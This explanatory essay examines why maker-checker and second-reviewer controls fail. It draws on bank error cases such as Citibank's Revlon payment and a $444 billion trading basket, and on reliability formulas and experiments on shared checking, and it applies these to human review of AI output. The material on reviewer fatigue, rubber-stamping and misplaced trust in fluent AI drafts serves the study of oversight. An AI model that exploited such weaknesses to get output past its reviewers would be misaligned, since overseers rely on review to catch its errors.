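# Why second-reviewer controls fail and what that implies for human oversight of AI output

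## What a second-reviewer control is

A second-reviewer control is a rule that work prepared by one party takes effect only after another party approves it. Banks use it for payments and changes to customer records, and call it dual control, maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. Hospitals use a version for dangerous drugs, and software teams use one for changes to shared code. More recently, it has become the usual safeguard for AI output. An AI system prepares a text, a piece of code, a decision or a payment instruction, and a person has to accept it before anyone uses it.

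### An ordinary payment

Suppose a company owes a supplier €48,200. A clerk in the accounts department, the maker, types in the supplier's name and account number, the amount, the currency and the date. The bank's software holds the payment until a colleague, the checker, reviews it. The checker compares the instruction with the invoice and with the bank details the company already has on file, then either releases the payment or sends it back.

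*Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a guide for business customers of the US bank Citi, defines the control by these two roles and requires a different person to fill each. In Citi's version, the customer nominates a pool of checkers, preferably at least three for each payment, so that payments aren't held up when one checker is on holiday. The customer also chooses which payments need a second person, by type or by value, so a firm that is short of staff can let small payments go out without a checker.

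Some organisations add a third role, the approver. The checker verifies the account number and the amount, and the approver, usually someone more senior, consents to spending the money. Citi's guide uses "checker" and "approver" for the same person, which is common and harmless in a small firm, but the two acts are different. Verifying a payment means comparing it with something outside it, such as the invoice, while approving it means using one's authority, which a person can do without comparing anything. From here on, "sign-off" means only the recorded act of approval, whether or not anyone checked anything first.

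### Three jobs for one control

Companies ask the second person to do several things at once. Kayhan lists four dangers that dual approval guards against: processing errors, payment scams, stolen passwords and dishonest employees. Processing errors are honest mistakes, like a wrong digit in an account number. The other three are kinds of fraud, which the control prevents partly by catching attempts and partly by discouraging them. Dual approval also records consent, which Kayhan's list leaves out, so that the organisation can show afterwards who agreed to the payment and when.

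Success at one of these jobs is poor evidence of success at another, because they work through different mechanisms. Deterrence acts on a person who is deciding whether to steal. An employee who knows that a colleague will see the payment may give up the idea, even if the colleague wouldn't read it carefully, because the employee fears that they might. But fear of the checker does nothing about a digit that a clerk has mistyped without noticing. So a company that has gone ten years without an internal theft has learned very little about whether its checkers would spot a wrong account number.

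A diligent checker who compares every field with the invoice will catch typing errors but may still approve a forged invoice, because the payment matches it. Catching the forgery takes a different check, such as calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

Consent is the easiest of the three to demonstrate, because an auditor can check the log for two names against every payment. But the log would look the same if the second person had approved each payment without reading it. In 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent hundreds of millions of dollars to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and the transfer had all the approvals the bank's procedure required. Someone who wants to know whether a review catches mistakes has to measure that directly.

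### Before release and after it

Dual approval is a preventive control, meaning it acts before any money leaves the account. Kayhan presents this as its main attraction, because the second person has a chance to stop a bad payment. An automatic limit that refuses any payment above €100,000 is also preventive, though it involves no person.

A detective control acts after release. The standard example is reconciliation, in which someone compares what happened with an independent record of what should have happened. The morning after our payment, an accountant might compare the bank statement with the list of unpaid invoices and notice that €48,200 went to an account that belongs to no supplier. Audits of past transactions are also detective controls, and a supplier calling to ask about a missing payment serves as an informal one.

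A preventive check delays every item, including the correct ones. A detective check avoids this delay but helps only if someone can still undo the damage, which depends on the kind of work. A programmer can often roll back a faulty code change within minutes. A payment may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates, but a letter can't be taken back once it has reached a customer. How soon the error is discovered also matters, and bank regulators' rules on loss data require banks to record the date they became aware of an event separately from the date it happened, where that is available.

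Talk about "human review" can blur the distinction between preventive and detective controls. A person who reads an AI system's payment instructions before they go out is a preventive control. If the same person instead reads a log of those payments at the end of the day, the control is detective, however closely they read.

### How banks classify processing mistakes

Banks are a good source of figures because they have to record what their mistakes cost. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* is the chapter on operational risk in the international rulebook for bank capital. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, rather than from borrowers defaulting or markets falling. For larger banks, past losses can raise the capital they must hold. The formula multiplies the average annual loss over ten years by fifteen and compares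 the result with a figure derived from the bank's accounts. National supervisors may remove this link between losses and capital, but the banks must still collect the data.

The chapter sorts losses into seven types. Processing mistakes belong under "execution, delivery and process management" (EDPM), which covers failed transaction processing and process management, as well as disputes with trading partners and vendors. Its examples include data entry errors, missed deadlines, accounting errors, missing legal documents and incorrect client records. Internal and external fraud are separate types. EDPM corresponds only roughly to the mistakes that dual control is meant to catch. A second reviewer's failure can lead to losses under at least three of the seven types, and several items under EDPM, such as disputes with suppliers, have little to do with second reviewers.

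EDPM's share of the money lost depends heavily on which years are counted. The Federal Reserve's *Operational Risk Model* (2025), which documents part of the US central bank's stress test for large banks, puts EDPM at 14.8% of those banks' gross operational losses between 2000 and 2022. External fraud accounts for 4.9% and internal fraud for 2.3%. The largest share, 72.5%, falls under "clients, products and business practices", which covers mis-selling and similar misconduct. Many of the losses in the data go back to the 2008 financial crisis. Without that category, EDPM makes up 54% of the remaining losses.

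More recent international figures come from ORX, an association through which banks pool their loss data. ORX's *Global banks report lowest operational risk losses in a decade* covers 82 banks in 2023, a year with unusually low losses from misconduct. The costliest type of loss, at almost €8 billion, was what ORX calls "transaction related", which includes failed processing and accounting errors. ORX counted 65,411 loss events averaging €231,651 each, or about €15.2 billion in total, so processing mistakes made up roughly half of the money lost.

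Their share of events is less certain. ORX attributes 36,811 of the 2023 events, or 56%, to fraud, so EDPM must account for less than 44%, because other types share the remainder. Total losses have fallen since. ORX puts them at €13.8 billion for 2024, against an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years, and attributes much of the drop to fewer conduct and transaction-related losses. *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (ORX, 2026) draws on 79 banks and reports a five-year low for 2025. Neither announcement gives an EDPM share, so the estimate of about half of losses is based on a single year.

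Shares of money lost and shares of events can differ this much because a few disasters account for much of the money. *Haste Makes Waste* (Frame, McLemore and Mihov, 2020) examined 376,443 loss events at 38 large US banking groups from 2001 to 2018. The average group lost $182 million a quarter, with a standard deviation of $1.4 billion, and a handful of catastrophic events made up a large part of the total. Zhao, El-Jahel and Margaritis studied more than 5,000 incidents at one large New Zealand bank between 2007 and 2023. They traced over half to human factors such as poor training and lapses in procedure, though these incidents tended to do less harm than others. The study covers only one bank, and "human factors" cuts across the Basel types, but the findings are consistent with errors being frequent and mostly small, with a rare one that is enormous.

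These figures leave out two things that matter when judging a review by them. Banks need not report losses below €20,000, so most small slips never appear. A payment that a checker stops causes no loss, so it leaves no entry. Loss data count only mistakes that got through every control, and nobody can work out from them how many the checkers caught.

### When the maker is an AI system

The same arrangement applies to AI work, except that an AI system does the first person's job. In the payment example, the AI system reads the supplier's invoice and fills in the name, account number and amount, and the clerk who used to type them looks at the result and approves it. A programmer who accepts AI-written code is also acting as a second reviewer, as is an insurance employee who signs an AI-drafted claims decision. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

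Kayhan's definition of dual approval requires two separate people, though, and the AI draft has only one person behind it, unlike the bank payment. Replacing the first person with AI also changes several other things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses many of them for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. It is a position paper that uses other people's research to support a thesis, so it is more useful here for describing the checker's situation than for measuring it.

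A human maker has to type each payment, which limits the checker's queue. An AI system can produce many drafts with little effort, so that limit disappears. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The users click through one permission request after another, and some stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

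AI errors can also be harder to spot than a clerk's. A tired clerk leaves a field blank or swaps two digits, which is often visible on the page, while an AI system can produce a wrong statement in the same confident, well-formed prose as a right one. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers also used shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

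A clerk who keeps sending out bad payments may lose the job, and one who steals may go to prison. An AI system in the maker's role faces neither risk, so the deterrent half of dual control no longer works on the maker. An outsider can still commit fraud by feeding the system a forged invoice, and an employee can by giving it dishonest instructions, but the person to deter is now someone other than the maker. Consent changes too, since the checker is the only person named in the record.

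Finally, the checker of an AI draft may never have done the task unaided. In a payments department, the checker has often worked as a maker and knows where mistakes tend to occur. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never build the skill needed to supervise it, and that experts have a similar problem at the edge of their expertise, such as when an experienced programmer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language. The checker is also often the person who asked for the draft and wants it finished, whereas a bank would normally separate those two roles.

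### Miss rate and escape rate

Two numbers describe how well a review catches mistakes. The miss rate is the share of defective items that the reviewer passes. The escape rate is the share of all items that go out with a defect.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 payments in a month and 50 of them contain an error. The reviewer looks at all 1,000, stops 40 of the faulty ones and passes the other 10. The miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The escape rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Provided that every draft goes through review, and that someone corrects or discards the ones the reviewer stops, the two are linked by a simple product:

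escape rate = share of drafts with a defect × miss rate

which here is 5% × 20% = 1%.

The miss rate and the escape rate can move in opposite directions. Say the company switches to a better AI system, and only 10 drafts in 1,000 now contain an error. The reviewer, who seldom sees a mistake any more, passes 6 of the 10. The miss rate has tripled to 60%, while the escape rate has fallen to 0.6%. A manager who follows only the escape rate would conclude that the review had improved, when only the drafts had. If the better system also leads the company to have 10,000 payments drafted a month, the same 0.6% escape rate results in 60 faulty payments, up from 10.

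## How reviewers missed large errors at banks

Banks' loss data can't show how often reviewers miss errors or how they miss them. Occasionally, a detailed account of one error that every reviewer missed becomes public because a judge has to settle the facts of a lawsuit or a regulator has to justify a fine. The account records who looked at which screen and when. It can't give a miss rate, but it can explain how people whose job was to check a payment failed to see what was wrong with it.

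Three of the four main cases below come from Citigroup companies. The important details in each case are what information the reviewers had, what other information would have exposed the error, and how the error was discovered.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting money from the company and passing it to the lenders. The loan wasn't due for another three years, and Revlon was in such poor shape that investors were trading pieces of the loan at 20% to 30% of face value. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, set out what happened next, and the Second Circuit repeated his findings almost word for word in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022).

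On 11 August, five lenders under one manager were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one. They were due interest up to that day, and Revlon decided to pay interest to all the other lenders too for administrative convenience, bringing the total to about $7.8 million. Nobody meant to repay the outstanding principal of about $894 million.

The easiest way to process the exchange in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, and perhaps the only way, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube sent payments to outside parties by default, so the staff then had to divert the principal, about 99% of the total, to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps money inside the bank.

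Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people: a maker, a checker and an approver. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and handled only Citibank's business. The checker was a team manager and had told the maker to start the job. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

According to Citibank's manual, a user who wanted to keep principal inside the bank had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker filled in only "principal", an understandable mistake because the label names what the user wants to divert. The checker and the approver both believed that this one field was enough. The checker compared the entry with his own mistaken understanding of the rule, so he saw what he would have entered himself.

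The checker then emailed the approver for consent, noting "Principal set to Wash". The approver replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to wash. Both men believed this, but the email gave the conclusion without the evidence. That made the approver's review a primed check, one made after hearing someone else's verdict. To disagree, he would have had to compare the screen with the manual. Looking at the screen alone wouldn't have helped, because he held the same mistaken belief about it.

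As the checker completed the last steps, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without stating the amount, and asked whether to continue. The warning matched what he expected, since $7.8 million of interest was due to go out, and he clicked yes. A correct payment would have triggered an identical warning, so the warning could not help him tell whether this payment was correct.

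The manual could have exposed the error before the money went out, if anyone had read the relevant page. A total could also have exposed it, since about $900 million would have been hard to mistake for $7.8 million. The bank also had an independent record of Revlon's money for the interest, which had arrived at 4:54 that afternoon. Comparing it with the outgoing payment would have revealed a gap of $894 million.

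The team was also working fast. The transfers went out at about six in the evening, judging by the appeal judges' mention of a lawsuit that some lenders filed roughly twenty hours later, at 2:06 the next afternoon. That left little more than an hour after Revlon's money arrived, and the job also included an interest schedule and statements for the lenders. More time might have helped if someone had used it to consult the manual, but not if three people who were already sure of the rule had just looked at the same field for longer.

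The man who had checked the payment found the error himself during the next morning's reconciliation. He was no better trained than the day before, but he was now looking at where the money had gone instead of how someone had filled in a form. He could see that $894 million had left the bank, whatever he believed about the form. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that he wasn't simply careless.

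Citibank asked for the principal back, and the managers for lenders who had received about $500 million refused. In 2021 Furman ruled they could keep it, under a New York rule that sometimes protects a creditor who receives a mistaken repayment. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022, because the recipients had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. The appeal concerned who was entitled to the money and left the findings about the three reviewers unchanged.

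### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The public account comes from the *Financial Times*, which saw an internal report and spoke to people familiar with the event. The Irish Times ran the article as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). This evidence is weaker than the Revlon findings because no court has examined the error, though Citi confirmed the outline.

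In mid-March, a filter for possible sanctions violations stopped four transactions, totaling $280, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citi soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with fifteen zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

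A second official, who was assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it at the start of the next business day, approved it. The article describes the maker's screen in some detail but not the checker's, so we can't tell whether the checker misread a long row of digits or never looked at the amount. The article also doesn't explain how $280 and fifteen zeros produced the figure of 81 trillion.

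Unlike the Revlon error, this one could be spotted without knowing the software, because the sum was more than thirty times Citigroup's total assets. An upper limit on the field would have blocked it. Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion* quotes Citi telling reporters that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed", so the bank may have had a limit on outgoing payments but not on what an employee could enter in its own ledger.

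Two people had already checked and approved the instruction when a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, about 90 minutes after the credit was posted. Citi reversed the entry several hours later. As with Revlon, the error was found by comparing balances after the event. This time both ledger accounts belonged to Citi, so the bank could reverse the entry without anyone else's cooperation and lost no money, even though the error was some ninety thousand times the size of the Revlon payment.

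### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through the firm's systems almost minute by minute.

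The notices don't mention a colleague who had to approve the order before it went out. The trader entered, checked and confirmed it alone, so the case is better evidence about warnings and monitoring teams than about human reviewers. It is still relevant to reviewing AI output, because a person who approves an AI agent's actions through a series of dialog boxes often works alone too.

#### What the trader saw

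The order was a basket, a single instruction to trade many shares together. A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The system accepted the size as either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

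The trader checked the size before continuing. One field normally showed the value of the whole basket, which the software calculated by multiplying the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down, and the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was just the number the trader had typed with the sign changed. The trader expected to see 58 million, and the minus sign may not have looked strange on a sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader relied on this one.

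At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screenfuls to read the rest. Sixty-five of the warnings concerned hard blocks, limits a trader can't override, and the other 646 concerned soft blocks, which a trader can click past. The pop-up had buttons to cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and the trader, who could use either without scrolling, chose to override.

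One soft block applied to the total value of the basket, with a threshold of $100 million. It should have been the most useful of the 711 warnings, but without market data the software couldn't calculate the total, so the message showed only that the figure "cannot be found". According to the PRA, this warning was also at the bottom of the list.

Hard blocks then removed 58 of the orders, because each was worth more than $2 billion or covered more than 200 million shares. No hard block applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped every order.

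The last box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", gave the value of what remained, about $196 billion. The figure was correct and more than three thousand times what the trader intended, but the trader clicked OK. Showing the amount in the final warning, which would have been the obvious fix after the Revlon payment, did not prevent this error. Neither notice explains why. One possibility is that a person who has just dismissed 711 warnings is unlikely to read another.

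#### How much went through

The regulators give different figures for the part of the basket that escaped, because they measure it at different points. The FCA's figures allow a reconstruction of the whole route:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Passed to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
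| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still running when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The PRA uses $196 billion, the value that got past the order system. The FCA's short public summary uses $189 billion, the value that reached the algorithm, and puts the blocked part at $255 billion, the sum of the $248 billion and the $7 billion. Actual sales came to $1.4 billion. Subtracting $163 billion from $189 billion leaves $26 billion, not $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference matches the amount sold, which may explain it, though neither regulator makes this connection in its notice.

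Those seven orders were refused because of a holiday, not because of the size of the basket, and the firm couldn't have counted on that. The algorithm also helped, because it was set to sell the shares in small pieces over the rest of the day, so only a little had been sold by the time anyone intervened. Even so, a main index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

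#### What the monitors missed

Two teams were supposed to notice this kind of trouble as it happened. The desk that normally watched the firm's own orders was on leave, and at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up, it handed over to a desk that usually looked after orders from outside clients. Within six seconds of the order going through, 284 alerts appeared on that desk's monitoring screen, each for an order above $25 million. The desk didn't escalate them. Clients were asking why the market had dropped, and the desk was phoning other traders and reading the newswires to find out, although the explanation was already on its monitoring screen.

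The other team watched for disorderly markets across the whole firm. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, so the team saw only eight, which gave it little idea of the scale. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no answer and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error, again through a separate record of the result, but this time while checking something else. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk system to make sure that a junior colleague had booked the client's side of the trade correctly. The trader expected it to show a holding of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, saw what had happened and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10.

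### Smaller failures at the same firm

The PRA's notice also covers the four years before the basket, and some of the smaller incidents are as informative as the large one. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a large shareholding to Citigroup from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk that handled rejections saw the rejected purchase, split it into smaller orders and sent the first back in time, but it didn't see the rejected sale until the market had closed. Citigroup had therefore bought two million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The desk responded sensibly to each alert it handled, but its software neither linked the two orders nor ranked alerts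 by size.

In November 2020, a trader on the desk that later entered the $444 billion basket closed a pop-up warning about price limits. This time the warning was accurate, because a software update had applied limits to orders that shouldn't have had them. The trader explained that the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. The firm had evidence of both weaknesses well over a year before the desk entered the basket.

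In May 2021, Citigroup's monitors missed a fault for a different reason. A software bug had switched off the control that detects duplicate orders, and the system began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. The monitoring teams' alerts depended on that control, so they received none, and their screens would have looked the same as if there were no problem. The exchange noticed, but the system had generated more than a million orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it.

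The notice also describes a second-reviewer control that people didn't use. A committee was supposed to approve any important change to the size limits in a system that sent price quotes to clients. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders who didn't know they needed approval changed one of those limits about 985 times without asking the committee, and 31 of the changes raised it.

### Samsung Securities and the ghost shares

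In April 2018 the South Korean brokerage Samsung Securities made the same kind of typing error. It meant to pay its employees a dividend of 1,000 won on each share they held through a company ownership plan, but credited them with 1,000 new shares for each share instead. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months* gives the total as 2,812,950,000 shares, worth 111.9 trillion won at the previous day's price. The intended dividend works out at about 2.8 billion won, so the error multiplied the payout by roughly forty thousand.

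The total was also tens of times the number of shares that the company's articles allowed it to issue. A program that compared the entry with that number would have rejected it without anyone's judgement. The Financial Services Commission banned the firm from taking on new investors for six months, fined it 144 million won and suspended its chief executive for three months, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Securities ordered to partially halt operations for 6 months* (2018). The case is better evidence about a missing limit than about a second reviewer, because the sanctions didn't depend on what an approver saw.

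The Samsung case differs in how the people who received the shares behaved. At least 16 employees sold some of them over 37 minutes, according to Aju Daily. Investors who lost money when the share price fell sued, and South Korea's Supreme Court has ordered the firm to pay the National Pension Service about 1.86 billion won, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*. An organisation that relies on somebody noticing a mistake after release has to consider who is likely to notice it and whether they would benefit from staying quiet. Citi's third employee had no reason to keep quiet about $81 trillion in the wrong account, but some of Samsung's employees could make money from the error, and Revlon's lenders had good reason to keep the money they had received by mistake.

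### Types of failure

Reviews failed in several ways in these cases, and most of the errors involved more than one. The right-hand column lists information that would probably have exposed each error, or a limit that would have stopped it.

| How the review failed | Where it happened | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers held the same false belief | Revlon: three people thought one field was enough | The manual, or the total leaving the bank |
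| A reviewer received a conclusion without the evidence | Revlon: "Principal set to Wash" | The payment instruction beside the manual's three requirements |
| The warning would have been the same for a correct item | Revlon: money would leave the bank, amount not given | The amount and the recipients |
| The reviewer checked a figure that only repeated the input | $444 billion basket: a value field showing −58 million | A total from a working price feed |
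| An unfamiliar screen had a dangerous starting value | $81 trillion credit: fifteen zeros already in the field | An empty field, or an upper limit |
| Important warnings were buried among many others | $444 billion basket: 711 warnings, 18 lines visible | One message with the total value |
| The correct figure was on screen and the user confirmed it | $444 billion basket: $196 billion in the final box | A hard block on the total |
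| No limit covered the quantity that was wrong | $444 billion basket; Samsung Securities | A cap on basket value, or on shares issued |
| Monitors were covering for others or saw a filtered view | $444 billion basket: 284 alerts not escalated, 226 filtered out | A single alert ranked by total value |
| The monitors relied on the control that had broken | Duplicate orders, May 2021 | A separate count of orders sent |
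| People didn't know that the review applied to them | 985 changes to a trading limit | A system that refused changes without approval |

Extra reviewers would help in some of these cases more than others. A fourth person from the same Revlon team would very likely have approved the payment, having learned the same rule. A second trader might well have caught the $444 billion basket, because the correct total was on the screen for anyone looking at it for the first time. A designer can estimate how much one reviewer's miss raises the chance that the next reviewer will also miss the error.

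### What public cases leave out

This evidence shows how review fails but not how often, because public cases, like loss data, leave out the payments that a checker stopped. Those payments don't count as near misses either, in the sense that The Irish Times reports. That term covers incidents in which a bank processes the wrong amount and then recovers the money, so every near miss has already got past whoever was supposed to review it.

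Citi's internal report listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and thirteen in 2023. Several former regulators and risk managers told the *Financial Times* that near misses of that size were unusual at American banks, but the comparison is uncertain because banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody has complete figures for the industry. The share of errors that Citi's reviewers missed also can't be worked out from the count alone, because it depends on how many errors they stopped. Ten misses in 2024 would be a miss rate of 10% if staff had made 100 errors of that size, but only 0.1% if they had made 10,000.

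The same problem affects which banks appear. Citigroup dominates this section partly because its lawsuit over the Revlon payment and the close regulatory scrutiny that followed produced public documents. A bank that recovered a mistaken payment from a cooperative client would have left no public record. Citigroup's controls may have been worse than its rivals', as its regulators' repeated criticisms suggest, but the number of published cases is poor evidence of that.

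A less obvious bias is that the public record contains only errors that something eventually caught. In the three large Citigroup cases, somebody compared the result with a separate record and found the mistake within a day. These cases don't show that reconciliation reliably catches what reviewers miss, because an error that reconciliation had also missed would never have become a case. The errors were also large enough to throw a bank's balances into disorder. A payment of $4,820 that should have been $4,280 could pass both the checker and the morning's reconciliation if both relied on the same wrong invoice.

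## Making the second check independent of the first

All three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment held the same mistaken belief about the loan software, so the later approvals added almost nothing to the first. An additional reviewer adds less the more often they miss the same errors as the people before them. Dependence is the degree to which one reviewer's miss makes the next reviewer's miss more likely, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly it reduces the benefit of a second check.

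### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 drafts, 500 of them defective, and a reviewer misses 20% of the defective ones, letting 100 through. A second reviewer with the same miss rate then checks everything the first passed. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, their miss rates multiply to give a combined rate of 4%, so 20 of the 500 defective drafts get past both.

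This works only if the second reviewer is just as likely to miss an error that the first missed as one that the first caught. Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still fail that condition, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 400 of the 500 faulty drafts contain an obvious error, which each reviewer misses 5% of the time, and the other 100 contain a subtle one, which each misses 80% of the time. Each reviewer working alone would still miss 20% of the errors, 20 obvious ones and 80 subtle ones. But when the second reviewer checks the drafts that the first passed, he misses one of the 20 obvious errors and 64 of the 80 subtle ones, so 65 faulty drafts go out instead of 20.

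A second veto also stops more good work. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the sound drafts they see, the first sends back 190 of 9,500, and the second sends back 186 of the remaining 9,310. Under full independence, the second reviewer stops 80 faulty drafts and 186 sound ones. That is worthwhile if a faulty draft means a lost payment and a wrongly rejected one means five minutes of rework, but it looks less so if each rejection delays a customer by a day.

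### The dependence formulas

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have had to put numbers on this problem for decades, because they need to know how likely it is that a worker makes a mistake and a colleague then fails to notice it. Their standard method comes from Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. It starts from *k*, the probability that the second person would fail if the first person's failure made no difference, and moves it some fraction *a* of the way towards certainty:

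probability that the second reviewer misses what the first missed = *k* + *a* × (1 − *k*)

If *a* is zero, the reviewers are independent. If *a* is one, the second reviewer misses everything the first did. Between these extremes, Swain and Guttmann placed three levels at about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the exact formulas, which use one twentieth, one seventh and one half. Applied to the 100 faulty drafts that the first reviewer passed, they give these results:

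| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate on what the first missed | Faulty drafts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 20% | 20 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 24% | 24 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 31% | 31 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 60% | 60 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

The pair's miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate times the figure in the third column, so a pair with high dependence misses 20% × 60% = 12% of defective drafts.

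An organisation can use the formula to calculate dependence from its own data. If a reviewer misses 20% of defective items in general but 60% of those that a colleague missed, the dependence between them is (60% − 20%) ÷ (100% − 20%), or 50%. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, the second reviewer missed 65 of the 100 errors that the first had missed, so the dependence was 56%. Differences in difficulty alone raised the dependence between two people who had never met above the handbook's "high" level.

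The formulas are much more precise than the evidence behind them, so the table is best read as a set of scenarios. Swain and Guttmann first spaced the levels at a quarter, a half and three quarters, but even low dependence then led to failure rates implausibly far above those for independence. They replaced these with what they called interim values. Yang and Park point out that analysts still use those values unchanged after more than forty years. Yang and Park's own estimates, from student operators starting up a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. But each estimate is based on only one or two occasions when both actions failed, and the pairs were steps by the same operator, not checks by two people.

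Swain and Guttmann expect more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities, and between tasks close together in time or space. They call complete independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". For routine work that several people check in turn, they recommend assuming high dependence and giving no credit for a third checker, because later checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the job as "make-work".

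Swain and Guttmann's evidence includes an experiment by Harris and Chaney at an electronics assembly plant. Experienced inspectors found 45% of the defects in the first inspection, about 15% more in each of the next two, and almost nothing new after the sixth. If the second inspection had been independent of the first, it would have found 45% of the remaining 55%, or about 25% of the total. Swain and Guttmann expected a steeper decline in ordinary plant work, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge.

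### When two people do worse than one

So far we have assumed that the first reviewer works as carefully as they would alone. But people who share responsibility often put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Suppose the first reviewer relaxes because someone else will also look, and misses 40% of the defective drafts. The second trusts the first and misses 60% of the defective drafts that get through. The pair misses 40% × 60% = 24%, so 120 faulty drafts go out, compared with 100 for one careful reviewer alone. With a second reviewer this weak, the pair does no better than one careful reviewer once the first reviewer's miss rate reaches a third.

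Swain and Guttmann called one version of this argument, that a worker makes more errors because a checker will follow, a misconception. They knew of no case in the kind of work they studied where a checker had made things worse overall. Their confidence depends on how good they assumed the checker was. For routine checks with a checklist they used a miss rate of 10%, which means the worker would have to make ten times as many errors before the pair did worse than an unchecked worker. If the checker misses 60%, the worker's errors would have to rise by only two thirds. Nobody had measured checkers in nuclear plants, so the 10% came from judgement and from industrial inspection studies, in which inspectors found anywhere from 30% to 90% of defects.

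Whether pairs do worse in practice therefore depends on how much people slacken when they share a check, and several experiments have measured that.

### Experiments on sharing a check

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, work in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. The participants did mental arithmetic and operated valves while an automatic system reported on the state of reaction chambers. They could verify each report by opening two readings. Some participants believed they alone were responsible for checking the reports. The others met a partner who would monitor the same chambers from the next workstation, and learned that the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance.

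Of 144 reports, people working alone fully checked about 112 on average. People with a partner each checked about 85, a quarter fewer, and the gap widened during the 48 minutes. At least one partner checked 125 of the reports, which wasn't significantly more than the 112 for one person. If each partner had checked as many reports as a person working alone, and their checks had overlapped only by chance, together they would have covered about 137.

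With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that a second person adds nothing. The automatic system also never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not whether they caught failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments with a system that sometimes failed. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined score was no better than one person's. Participants who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and together each pair found more failures than one person did.

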